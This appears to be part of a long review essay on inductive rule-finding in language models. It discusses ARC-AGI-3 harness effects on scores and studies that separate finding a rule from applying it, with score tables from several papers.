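OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. This does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Opus 5, although some coverage suggested it was, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on hidden games that are harder than the public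 ones.

ARC Prize kept its harness plain because of tests it ran before launch. It paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a harness encodes its designers' strategy and helps only where that strategy fits.

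Memory settings are different because they contain no strategy for any game. Chollet accepts this point in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he calls general-purpose settings fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, and asks that settings and costs be clearly reported.

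ARC Prize has since published scores from both arrangements. Its Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the 55 semi-private games. Costs are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

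| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Under the Standard harness, lower effort costs more because the model needs more actions to finish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than with the Standard harness at max effort.

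This last result doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation. A model that does no private reasoning has little of it to retain, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a usable history of what the model saw and did. The headline scores combine both settings, so they don't show the effect of each one.

Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that circulated widely after the launch, because the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

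The newer models show the same gap. Faisal reports the Standard scores below and the adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models. The remaining figure, for Claude, comes from ARC Prize's list. It must be an adapter score because it is higher than Claude's Standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
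| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads in one column and GPT-6.2 in the other. The Standard harness treats companies alike, which is an advantage when ranking them. The adapter scores are better evidence of whether models can induce rules, because forgetting a rule between turns is a different fault from never having found it. A model that has to rediscover the rules on every move may look as if it applies them inconsistently.

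Astra's notes are relevant to the argument that end-to-end models lack structure. ARC Prize found that the model described unfamiliar games in compact symbolic form, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Das and colleagues had to design their 22 patterns by hand, whereas Astra devised its own notation during play. Its training was enough to get it to write explicit rules as ordinary text, although someone who favors the structural view could fairly say that this shows explicit rules are useful.

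### Whether the scores reflect familiarity with ARC

Chollet and colleagues, who run the ARC benchmark, raise the most serious objection. They argue that reasoning models do well when the training data covers the subject and answers can be checked automatically. They say human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. ARC puzzles meet both conditions, because public examples are plentiful and a program can compare two grids.

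*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a verifier checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating the process could produce millions of puzzles. The model might then have been trained on something close to each hidden puzzle, and would recognise the rule with little need to induce it. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it.

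There is fairly little direct evidence that the models had practised on near-copies of the test puzzles, which the objection depends on. OpenAI trained o3-preview on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names without being told of them, which shows only that it had seen the format.

On ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (81.7% and 83.9%) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (2.55% and 72.44%). This gap is roughly what one would expect if some models had learned to do grid puzzles without becoming good at finding rules in general. But it could also come from differences in exploration and planning, which the ARC-AGI-3 games require, or in the harnesses used, which the list doesn't give.

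Defenders of the scores reply that ARC Prize uses puzzles that developers haven't seen. The semi-private puzzles could leak, because they pass through companies' servers during testing. The fully private puzzles stay off those servers, and contest entries running without internet access have now passed 90% on them as well, so it is unlikely that models are just remembering the answers. This is a weaker reply to the objection about practice, because the hidden puzzles are designed to resemble the public ones.

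The result on ARC-AGI-3 is a better reply. Its designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. They also published only 25 games and kept 110 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one. Practice on the public games should therefore help much less, yet Astra still scored 99.9% on hidden ones. This score doesn't rule out practice on large numbers of artificial games in the same style, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* itself raises. Astra's score came six months after the benchmark's launch, which is enough time to generate many such games.

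Success in other fields also doesn't show that more training and computation have largely removed the failure. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the same abilities in this year's AI proofs in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof, so mathematics is one of the fields where the knowledge-coverage argument predicts success.

It is also unclear how much a model's practice should count against it. Demonstrations always fit more than one rule, so a solver has to know which rules designers consider natural, and ARC's public training puzzles exist partly to teach this. A model that has practised on a million puzzles has learned this convention very well, but it still has to work out which rule governs a new puzzle, unless that puzzle is nearly a copy of one it has seen. Familiarity probably explains part of the rise in scores, but the ARC-AGI-3 results make it unlikely to explain all of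 it. High scores also don't show which rules the models are using.

### Training models on induction itself

One way to test whether practice is what matters is to train a model on induction outside ARC and see whether it improves on kinds of problem it hasn't practised. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with problems that have no single right answer. In a typical problem, the model reads about a few matches in an invented sports competition and rates one player's strength from 0 to 100. Three wins and a loss are compatible with many ratings, some more probable than others.

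Good training data for such questions is scarce, so the researchers generated it. A language model invents a scenario with several questions, then writes a probabilistic program, which is code that states how hidden facts (such as strength) produce observed ones (such as wins). Running the program yields a probability for every possible answer. The researchers then train a smaller model to match the whole distribution by minimising

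L = −Σ p_k log p̂_k,

where p_k is the program's probability for the answer k and p̂_k is the model's. A model that puts everything on one number does badly if the program considers several numbers plausible. The program is needed only for training. Afterwards the model answers alone.

The full dataset has 14,912 scenarios from sports, healthcare and general life. Zhang and colleagues used it to train two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. They kept whole patterns of evidence out of the training data, such as a player who wins consistently but loses one match, to check that the models weren't just learning templates. Training brought the models' estimates considerably closer to the programs' answers, including on the held-out patterns. Training on sports alone also helped with healthcare questions, and training on all three areas helped more.

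This supports the view that training can repair weak induction, even in small models and without a symbolic component when answering. It also gives some support to the knowledge-coverage argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model in general but did worse on these questions than the untrained Llama, so skill at one kind of induction apparently doesn't guarantee skill at another.

The comparison with Gemini isn't entirely fair, since the standard of correctness was a program from the same pipeline that produced the training data. The trained models had thousands of chances to learn the assumptions built into those programs, while Gemini may have made different but reasonable assumptions about how strength relates to winning. But the trained models also came closer to human judgements of sports scenarios, so they had learned more than the assumptions of one set of programs.

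## The view that finding a rule and applying it are separate abilities

Rule induction may involve two separate abilities, finding a rule and applying it. The explanations so far treat it as one ability, which end-to-end models either lack by design or gain with enough training. If there are two, a model may propose the right rule but apply it wrongly, or answer correctly while stating a wrong rule. A low benchmark score could then come from a failure in either ability, and a remedy for one might not help the other.

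### Proposing rules and running them

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, measured GPT-4's ability to find rules separately from its ability to apply them. In their procedure, GPT-4 reads the demonstrations and proposes up to five rules. An interpreter, an ordinary program that can execute rules, runs each one on every demonstration and selects the rule that fits the most. If that rule misses some demonstrations, GPT-4 receives them with the expected and actual outputs and revises the rule. The cycle runs at most three times. When a rule is in plain English, GPT-4 translates it into Python so the interpreter can run it.

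They used four sets of problems. In ACRE, the solver must work out which objects switch on a light. In MiniSCAN, commands made of invented words translate into sequences of colours. For example, if "siun" means blue and "mcneilt" means repeat three times, "siun mcneilt" becomes "blue blue blue". In List Functions, the rules transform lists of numbers, and MiniARC has ARC-style puzzles on 5×5 grids.

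Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply its own final rules to new inputs, and compared its answers with the interpreter's.

| Problem set | Test inputs right, interpreter | Test inputs right, GPT-4 | Problems fully right, interpreter | Problems fully right, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACRE | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
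| MiniARC | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

The rules are the same either way, so the losses come from misapplying them. The drop from 85% to zero on MiniSCAN is the best known of these results, but it exaggerates the problem. Each MiniSCAN problem has ten test commands, so at 67.6% accuracy per command, independent errors would leave only about 2% of problems fully right. The hundred problems also reuse one set of examples with different invented words, so GPT-4 would score zero if it always got one type of command wrong. The fall in per-command accuracy from 93.3% to 67.6% is a fairer measure. On List Functions, the same comparison shows a loss of only about five points.

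GPT-4's skill at proposing rules also depended on help from the interpreter. When GPT-4 proposed a single rule with no feedback, executing that rule exactly gave the right answer for 51.6% of the List Functions inputs. When GPT-4 answered end-to-end, it got 65.1% right, so it must have correctly answered many inputs that its stated rule would have gotten wrong. The difference was larger on MiniARC, where executing the rule got 5.9% right and answering end-to-end got 33.1%.

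GPT-4 also tended to revise its existing rule when it needed a new one. In one case, it began with "remove the value 2" and changed this to removing 6 if the list contains a 6, and otherwise removing 2. Revisions like this turn a rule into a list of exceptions, and they can't fix a first guess that was entirely wrong.

A model that applies rules poorly can also end up with worse rules, because it may reject a correct rule or keep a false one when it checks them against the examples. The MiniSCAN results suggest this happened. GPT-4 got 67.6% of commands right when it applied rules that the interpreter had checked, but 46.3% in a similar procedure where GPT-4 also did the checking. When a model's rule fits only some of the examples, the cause may therefore be a mistake in applying the rule during checking.

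### Finding the rule and being told it

In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) at UCLA and Amazon separated finding a rule from applying it more sharply. They gave models the same problems in two forms. In one, the model was told the rule and had to apply it. In the other, it saw eight examples and had to write a Python function, which an interpreter then ran on the test inputs.

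One set of problems involved addition in an unknown base. Suppose an example gives 76 + 76 = 174. In the last column, 6 + 6 is 12 but the written digit is 4, so the carry is worth 8, which is the base. In that base, 36 + 33 is 71. Other problems used sentences with a changed word order, maps with altered compass directions, and ciphers.

The functions GPT-4 wrote gave the correct output for every test input on every kind of problem. But when Cheng and colleagues told it the rule, GPT-4 rarely reached perfect accuracy and did worse on unfamiliar rules, such as base-9 addition, than on base-10 addition. They concluded that applying rules is harder for language models than finding them.

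But the arithmetic prompt described the task as adding two numbers in an unknown base, so the model only had to work out the base. Cheng and colleagues chose problems where only one function fits, and they acknowledge that the arithmetic task would be overwhelmingly complex if any rule were allowed. In a typical induction puzzle, the solver has to choose among many rules that fit, and GPT-4's perfect score here is poor evidence that it could do that.

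Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, got nearly the opposite result with linear functions, y = ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers from −20 to 20. Two examples are enough to identify such a function. If −10 gives −213 and 9 gives 167, the output rises by 380 while the input rises by 19, so a is 20 and b is −13. GPT-4 Turbo answered 30% of new inputs correctly from five examples, and 96% when the researchers told it the function.

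The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Multiplying by 20 and subtracting 13 is ordinary arithmetic, which is very common in training data, while base-9 addition is probably rare there. Cheng and colleagues attribute success at applying rules to how often the task appeared in training. Whether applying a rule is harder than finding it seems to depend on how familiar the steps are.

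Liu and colleagues also tested whether models predict outputs by using the rules they state. If GPT-3.5 did so, it should have predicted better on the functions it had identified correctly, but the correlation was 0.0013, effectively zero. The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4 Turbo because the functions it settled on were consistently right. Yet it scored only 30% when answering directly, so it often failed to use a function it could identify when asked.

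The other experiments gave less clear results, and models sometimes gained little from being given correct rules. In an invented language of colour words, GPT-4 Turbo did better with its own rules, some of them wrong, than with the correct ones. For Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, a correct word list and grammar sketch barely improved most models' translations.

### Answering from nearby demonstrations

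Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, argue that when a model answers correctly without knowing the rule, it relies on the demonstrations that most resemble the test input.

One study tested models on rules that transform short lists of digits by adding, copying, scaling, replacing or swapping elements. For each problem, a model had to state the rule and, separately, give the output for a new list. With five demonstrations of five-digit lists, Claude 3.5 stated the correct rule in 22% of problems but gave the correct output in 65%. GPT-4o's figures were 35% and 58%.

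To test whether outputs are just easier to guess than rules, Li and colleagues altered one demonstration so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on outputs. Blind guesses wouldn't depend on the demonstrations, so guessing can't explain most of the correct outputs. Stating a rule could still be the harder task, because a rule must be right for every input and an output for only one.

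The researchers defined the distance between a demonstration's input x and the test input t as the largest difference at any position, which mathematicians call the Chebyshev distance:

d(x, t) = max_k |x_k − t_k|.

The lists [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] differ by 1 in the middle and match elsewhere, so their distance is 1. Li and colleagues called a demonstration near if every number was within a chosen radius of the number in the same position in the test input, partly near if only some were, and far if none was. They built prompts that each contained only one kind of demonstration. These are GPT-4o's scores on five-digit lists with a radius of 1.

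| Demonstrations in the prompt | 3 demonstrations | 5 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All near | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| All partly near | 48% | 69% | 75% |
| All far | 46% | 49% | 61% |
| Chosen at random | 52% | 66% | 76% |

GPT-4o did best when the examples were clustered near the test input. A solver that had worked out the general rule would not need such examples, which are, if anything, less informative about the rule than more varied ones.

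This could produce correct answers on inputs close to a demonstration and errors on inputs further away. Suppose the rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], and one demonstration takes [3, 3, 7] to [10, 10, 7]. For the test input [3, 4, 7], a model can copy that output and raise both 10s by one, which gives the correct [11, 11, 7]. In effect, it has used the rule "add 7 to the second element", which works only when the third element is 7. On [9, 0, 2], the same shortcut gives [7, 7, 2], but the correct output is [2, 2, 2].

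Li and colleagues tested for this pattern by taking problems where GPT-4o had answered the test input correctly and giving it five more inputs governed by the same rule. With near demonstrations, accuracy within distance 1 of the original test input was above 90% in one setting. Accuracy declined as the new inputs moved further away, and in another setting it was about 50% across the full range of inputs. Models repeatedly show the same fault on benchmarks with several test inputs, solving one input and missing the next.

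Still, nearby demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. If the digits are evenly distributed, fewer than one in 500 random five-digit lists will be within distance 1 of the test input, so near demonstrations contributed almost nothing to GPT-4o's 66% accuracy with five random demonstrations. It also got 49% right when every demonstration was far from the test input at every position, where copying and adjusting should rarely work. GPT-4o probably picked up some of the general pattern, even where it couldn't state the rule, and near demonstrations made its answers more accurate.

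### Where an induced rule acts inside a model

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, looked for the induced rule inside three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models classified sentences by sentiment, or questions by type, from labelled demonstrations. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for which label went with which class, so any difference in a model's answer had to come from the rule implied by the labels.

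They focused on attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions in a prompt to the position where the model is writing. They took the information attention carried from particular positions in one prompt and substituted it into the model's processing of the other. Substituting the information from the demonstrations' labels reproduced 91% to 99% of the rule's effect on the answer, compared with only 2% to 11% for the demonstrations' input text.

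The models had still used the text. When Chen and colleagues broke the pairing between sentences and labels, the models followed the sentiment rule only 42% to 54% of the time, about chance level for two labels. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes an explanation in which a model first encodes each demonstration's text and then merges it into the label that follows, so the label position holds a record of both.

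Such a record would fit a model that compares the new input with stored examples, as *MIRAGE* suggests. But a model could just as well store a general rule at those positions, so the location alone doesn't show which one it stores.

The experiments on failures give more direct evidence about whether the two abilities are separate. When a model chose the wrong label, Chen and colleagues amplified the demonstrations' contribution. At the highest setting, this corrected only 22.5% of the failures, while random changes of the same size corrected none. So in at least some of these cases, the induced rule was influencing the answer but not determining it. The problems had one-word answers, so the study doesn't show how a model carries out a rule with many steps.

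### Rules a model can explain but not follow

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes models that explain a procedure correctly but apply it incorrectly. When asked to compare 9.9 and 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave correct instructions and correctly compared the same two numbers as an example.

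Zhang traces this to the design and training of language models. A model's internal representation of a number blends its many uses, such as 9.11 as a decimal and as a software version. The network's layers only approximate arithmetic. Training to predict the next symbol never connects the text of a procedure with carrying it out. Zhang expects these limits to persist as models grow.

The decimal example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude made the comparison correctly when it wrote out the steps, so it could carry out the procedure under some conditions. Zhang restricts the analysis to models without tools or scaffolding, and cites a proof that intermediate steps let a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Zhang thinks such steps compensate for the underlying limits without removing them. If so, errors should return as procedures get longer.

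Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested this view by giving models the rule. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might have been following "quus", a rule that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Correct sums of numbers below 57 fit both rules, so a tester has to use larger numbers to tell which one is being followed.

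The researchers gave each model two numbers and a fixed procedure for adding them. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, remove the last digits of the two numbers and repeat, recording every step. For 47 + 25, the first step is to write 2 and carry 1, and the second is to write 7, which gives 72. Longer sums repeat the same rule for more steps.

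Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. A constant error rate per digit would explain much of Qwen's decline. Its five-digit score implies an error rate of about 2% per digit, and at that rate it would get 48% of 35-digit sums right. Llama's drop is harder to explain this way, since its five-digit error rate would still leave about a quarter of the 35-digit sums correct.

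The recorded steps show that Qwen executed the procedure correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. In the other 66, it presumably used a more familiar method, even though the prompt had supplied the rule and asked for every step. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model followed a rule, whether it induced the rule or was told it.

Barman and colleagues found that a model can misapply even a rule it wrote itself. They asked Qwen3-32B to write a general formula for each of 214 word problems. For example, the formula is (a − b − c)d for someone who collects *a* eggs, uses *b* and then *c* of them, and sells the rest for *d* each. The model wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to a similar problem with new numbers, but only 90 when the numbers were much larger.

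### Errors in reading the grid

A model has to read the input correctly before it can find or apply a rule, and reading mistakes can look like faults in reasoning. If the model misreads a demonstration, it may state a rule that contradicts the actual demonstration, so the rule appears to fit only some of the examples. If it misreads the test input, it will appear to have misapplied the rule even when it applied the correct rule correctly to what it read.

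Qiu and colleagues' supplementary results include a test of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on pictures of the MiniARC puzzles. The model answered 1.3% of test inputs correctly when the cells were coloured and 12.2% when they contained digits. The rules were the same in both cases, so reading the cells probably accounts for much of the difference. GPT-4 got 33.1% right when it received the grids as text. Beger and colleagues later found a gap between text and images on ConceptARC too, with much stronger models.

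Presenting a grid as text doesn't entirely remove the difficulty of recognizing shapes. When a prompt lists the grid row by row, cells that touch vertically end up far apart, so a model still has to reconstruct the shapes. A cleaner test would have the model transcribe each grid before looking for a rule, so that testers could count transcription errors separately.

The KiVA results from Das and colleagues come close to separating finding a rule from applying it. Without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually specify the change but often chose the wrong picture, which looks as if it had found the rule but applied it poorly. But choosing the picture also meant inspecting several new ones, so misperception could have caused some of those errors.

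### How far the split depends on the model

Having the model write its rule as a program, which an interpreter then runs, is a good practical way to avoid errors in applying the rule, and it is why later systems built searches around proposed rules. This approach still treats finding a rule and applying it as separate jobs, because the model does only the first. It also works only when the model can put the rule into code. On MiniARC, even after three rounds of revision, GPT-4's rules gave the right output for 18.7% of inputs, compared with 33.1% when it answered directly.

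Long reasoning raises a more serious objection. Most of the early experiments asked for an immediate answer, which left models little room to apply a rule step by step. GPT-4 Turbo may have gotten only 30% of the linear functions right because it had no room to work out a and b first. The strongest models of late 2026 write long chains of thought and solve nearly all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without the testers supplying an interpreter, so they must be applying their rules accurately to whole grids. Even the 2025 reasoning models that Beger and colleagues tested usually produced grids that matched their stated rules.

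The large gaps that Qiu and colleagues and *MIRAGE* measured are therefore best read as facts about the models of 2023 and 2024. Smaller models still show a version of the split, as Qwen3-32B does on long sums. Barman and colleagues' results don't show how a frontier model would do on the same test. If its errors are also occasional slips, a model with a lower error rate would still fail, but on longer inputs, and a benchmark with grids of at most 30×30 might be too small to show those failures.

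The two abilities are also less independent than the name of this view suggests. An end-to-end model has to apply a candidate rule to check it, so training that makes each step more reliable should improve both the rules it finds and the answers it gives. That could be why both abilities improved together once developers trained models to reason. Because the abilities are linked, separating them is more useful for diagnosing a particular wrong answer than for predicting which kind of failure will be permanent.

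## Do the rules that models state fit every demonstration?

The best direct evidence comes from Beger and colleagues, who labelled several thousand rules that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 stated for the ConceptARC puzzles. When the puzzles were presented as text, 14% to 31% of the rules failed on the demonstrations, depending on the model. Partial fit was therefore fairly common in 2025, but not the usual outcome. The developers have since replaced all three models.

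### How often the rules failed

The team counted each test input as a separate task, for a total of 480, and the models had one attempt at each. One member of the team labelled each rule and a second reviewed it. When four people independently labelled a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so the shares below are approximate.

Beger and colleagues report the labels separately for right and wrong grids. Combining the two gives these shares of all 480 tasks, for models with medium reasoning effort and Python access.

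| Model and format | Grids right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 14.6% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 21.9% | 30.6% | 1.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 18.5% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 68.8% | 14.0% |
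| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 2.7% |

Using Python made little difference to o3's accuracy in text but a large difference in images. Without it, o3 got 77.1% of grids right in text and 5.6% in images. The "incorrect" label also covers rules that fit none of the demonstrations, so rules that fit only some of them are somewhat rarer than the "incorrect" figures in the table.

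People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0% of grids right. The experimenters kept people's rules only for correct grids, so the fair comparison is with the rules that models stated for their own correct grids.

| Solver (correct grids only) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
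| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Humans | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Among correct answers, 5.0% of the human rules that could be classified contradicted a demonstration, close to o3's 6.3%. The big difference was in unintended rules, which were about five times as common for o3.

These rates describe a model's general behaviour better than its behaviour on a given puzzle. When the team ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule got the same label in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. o3 stated the intended rule for 85.8% of the tasks in at least one of its text runs, so it could often find that rule, but not reliably.

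### How a partial fit becomes an unintended rule

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude and a human participant both stated this rule, but o3 deleted all the smallest objects, and Gemini deleted the first two objects when ordered by size and then colour number.

Gemini's rule fits every demonstration, so in each one the top and bottom objects must also come first in Gemini's order. This means o3's rule can fail in only two ways. If one of the two objects is larger than the other, the rule deletes only the smaller one. If a third object ties with them for smallest, the rule deletes all three.

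Checking the rule against every example would reveal either error. But an obvious repair is to change the rule to "delete exactly two objects" and add a tie-break, which gives Gemini's unintended rule.

Longer reasoning may similarly help o3 find a rule that fits the demonstrations, but not the one the designer meant. With text input and no Python, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium cut its incorrect rules from 24.6% of tasks to 16.9%. Its unintended rules rose from 20.6% to 28.3%, while its intended rules rose only from 53.5% to 54.6%.

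### Whether accuracy misstates competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (a test score) from competence (the ability the test is supposed to measure). Beger and colleagues argue that accuracy can overstate the models' competence at humanlike abstraction on text puzzles and understate it on image puzzles. On text puzzles, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people (or 9% if unclassifiable rules are excluded). On image puzzles, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

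The claim about images is well supported. The gap was largest for o3 without Python, which stated the intended rule in 30.4% of tasks but got only 5.6% of grids right. Much of the difficulty came from misreading the grids. When the models had Python, the team found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Many of the "incorrect" labels for images may therefore come from misread demonstrations, which makes them poor evidence of partial fit.

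Whether accuracy on text tasks overstates a model's competence depends on the model. Over all tasks, o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than its share of intended rules, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude's was 2.5 points lower, because Claude stated the intended rule for 64 of the 216 grids it got wrong. A few of those grids were only in the wrong format, and accepting other formats raises Claude's accuracy to 59.2%, just above its share of intended rules. So accuracy didn't overstate Claude's competence by much, if at all. Claude and o3 found the intended rule equally often, but o3's accuracy was 20 points higher, which would make o3 look much better at abstraction to anyone comparing them by accuracy.

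All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. When puzzles were presented as text, and excluding unclear rules and malformed grids, the stated rule matched the output grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 92.4% of Claude's and 94.5% of Gemini's. But a model could have found the grid without using its rule, as GPT-4 sometimes seems to have done in 2023. A harder test would be to check whether each stated rule also predicts the model's answers on the puzzle's other two test inputs.

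### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Beger and colleagues don't consider unintended rules incorrect. In the text version, the digits are in the prompt, and nobody has tested whether people shown digits would also use them.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule erased a magenta cell if it touched a black region that reached the edge of the grid. The team classed this rule as a stand-in for containment, but it is close to a definition of "outside."

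Still, the models got many answers wrong because of unintended rules. The counts behind the first table show how often a model's grid was right for each kind of rule it stated in text.

| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

The stated rules probably caused most of these failures, because the grids nearly always followed them, though hard puzzles may lead to both odd rules and wrong grids. The bottom row shows that a rule that contradicts a demonstration can still give the right test output, as "take the maximum" does on [6, 8, 1].

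A few unintended rules pass every test in the benchmark. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour with the lowest density, meaning its number of cells divided by the area of the box around it. This rule works on the demonstrations and all three test inputs, but it would fail on a stack whose bottom shape was dense. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what one wants to know. Claude solved the puzzle as set, but this doesn't show that it understood which shape was underneath.

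Rules based on colour numbers are easier to fault, because the numbers are arbitrary. In a preliminary test, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The team takes this as a sign that the model has overfitted to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder to read, and the team didn't examine GPT-5.2's rules, so the drop doesn't show how often the model relied on numerical patterns.

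### Rules that fit everything shown and fail on new cases

Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested newer models on a related task in which software checks each rule exactly. The model is given several small "worlds", each containing 9 to 12 objects, along with their properties and the links between them. It is also given a default, such as "any object linked to a P object is a Q object", which some objects break. It must write a single formula that picks out the exceptions in every world, marking as few objects as possible. The worlds serve as demonstrations, although they aren't input-output pairs.

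A formula is valid in a world if the default holds there once the marked objects are exempt. Between January and March 2026, Batzoglou gave 600 of these problems to eleven models, then tried each formula on five more worlds that the model hadn't seen. These are the failures that concern validity, out of 6,367 answers. (The paper also gives a total of 6,571, with slightly different counts.)

| Failure | Answers | Share |
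| --- | --- | --- |
| Invalid in every given world | 769 | 12.1% |
| Valid in some given worlds but not all | 612 | 9.6% |
| Valid in every given world, invalid in at least one held-out world | 1,511 | 23.7% |

The second row is partial fit in the strict sense. The third corresponds to a rule like `x[1]`, which fits all the evidence but fails on new inputs, and it was about two and a half times as common as the second. Two weak models, GPT-4o and Hermes 4, produced about 70% of the answers in the first two rows combined. The stronger models rarely failed to fit the given worlds.

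| Model | Valid in all given worlds | Valid in all held-out worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% |

GPT-5.4 did worst of the newer models on held-out worlds because it went furthest in avoiding unnecessary exceptions. Its valid formulas marked fewer objects as exceptions than any other model's, but they averaged 66 symbols, compared with 11 to 15 for most of the other strong models. Many of them split the given worlds into cases, much as a lookup rule does. Only 28.5% of the formulas that fit the given worlds also fit the new ones.

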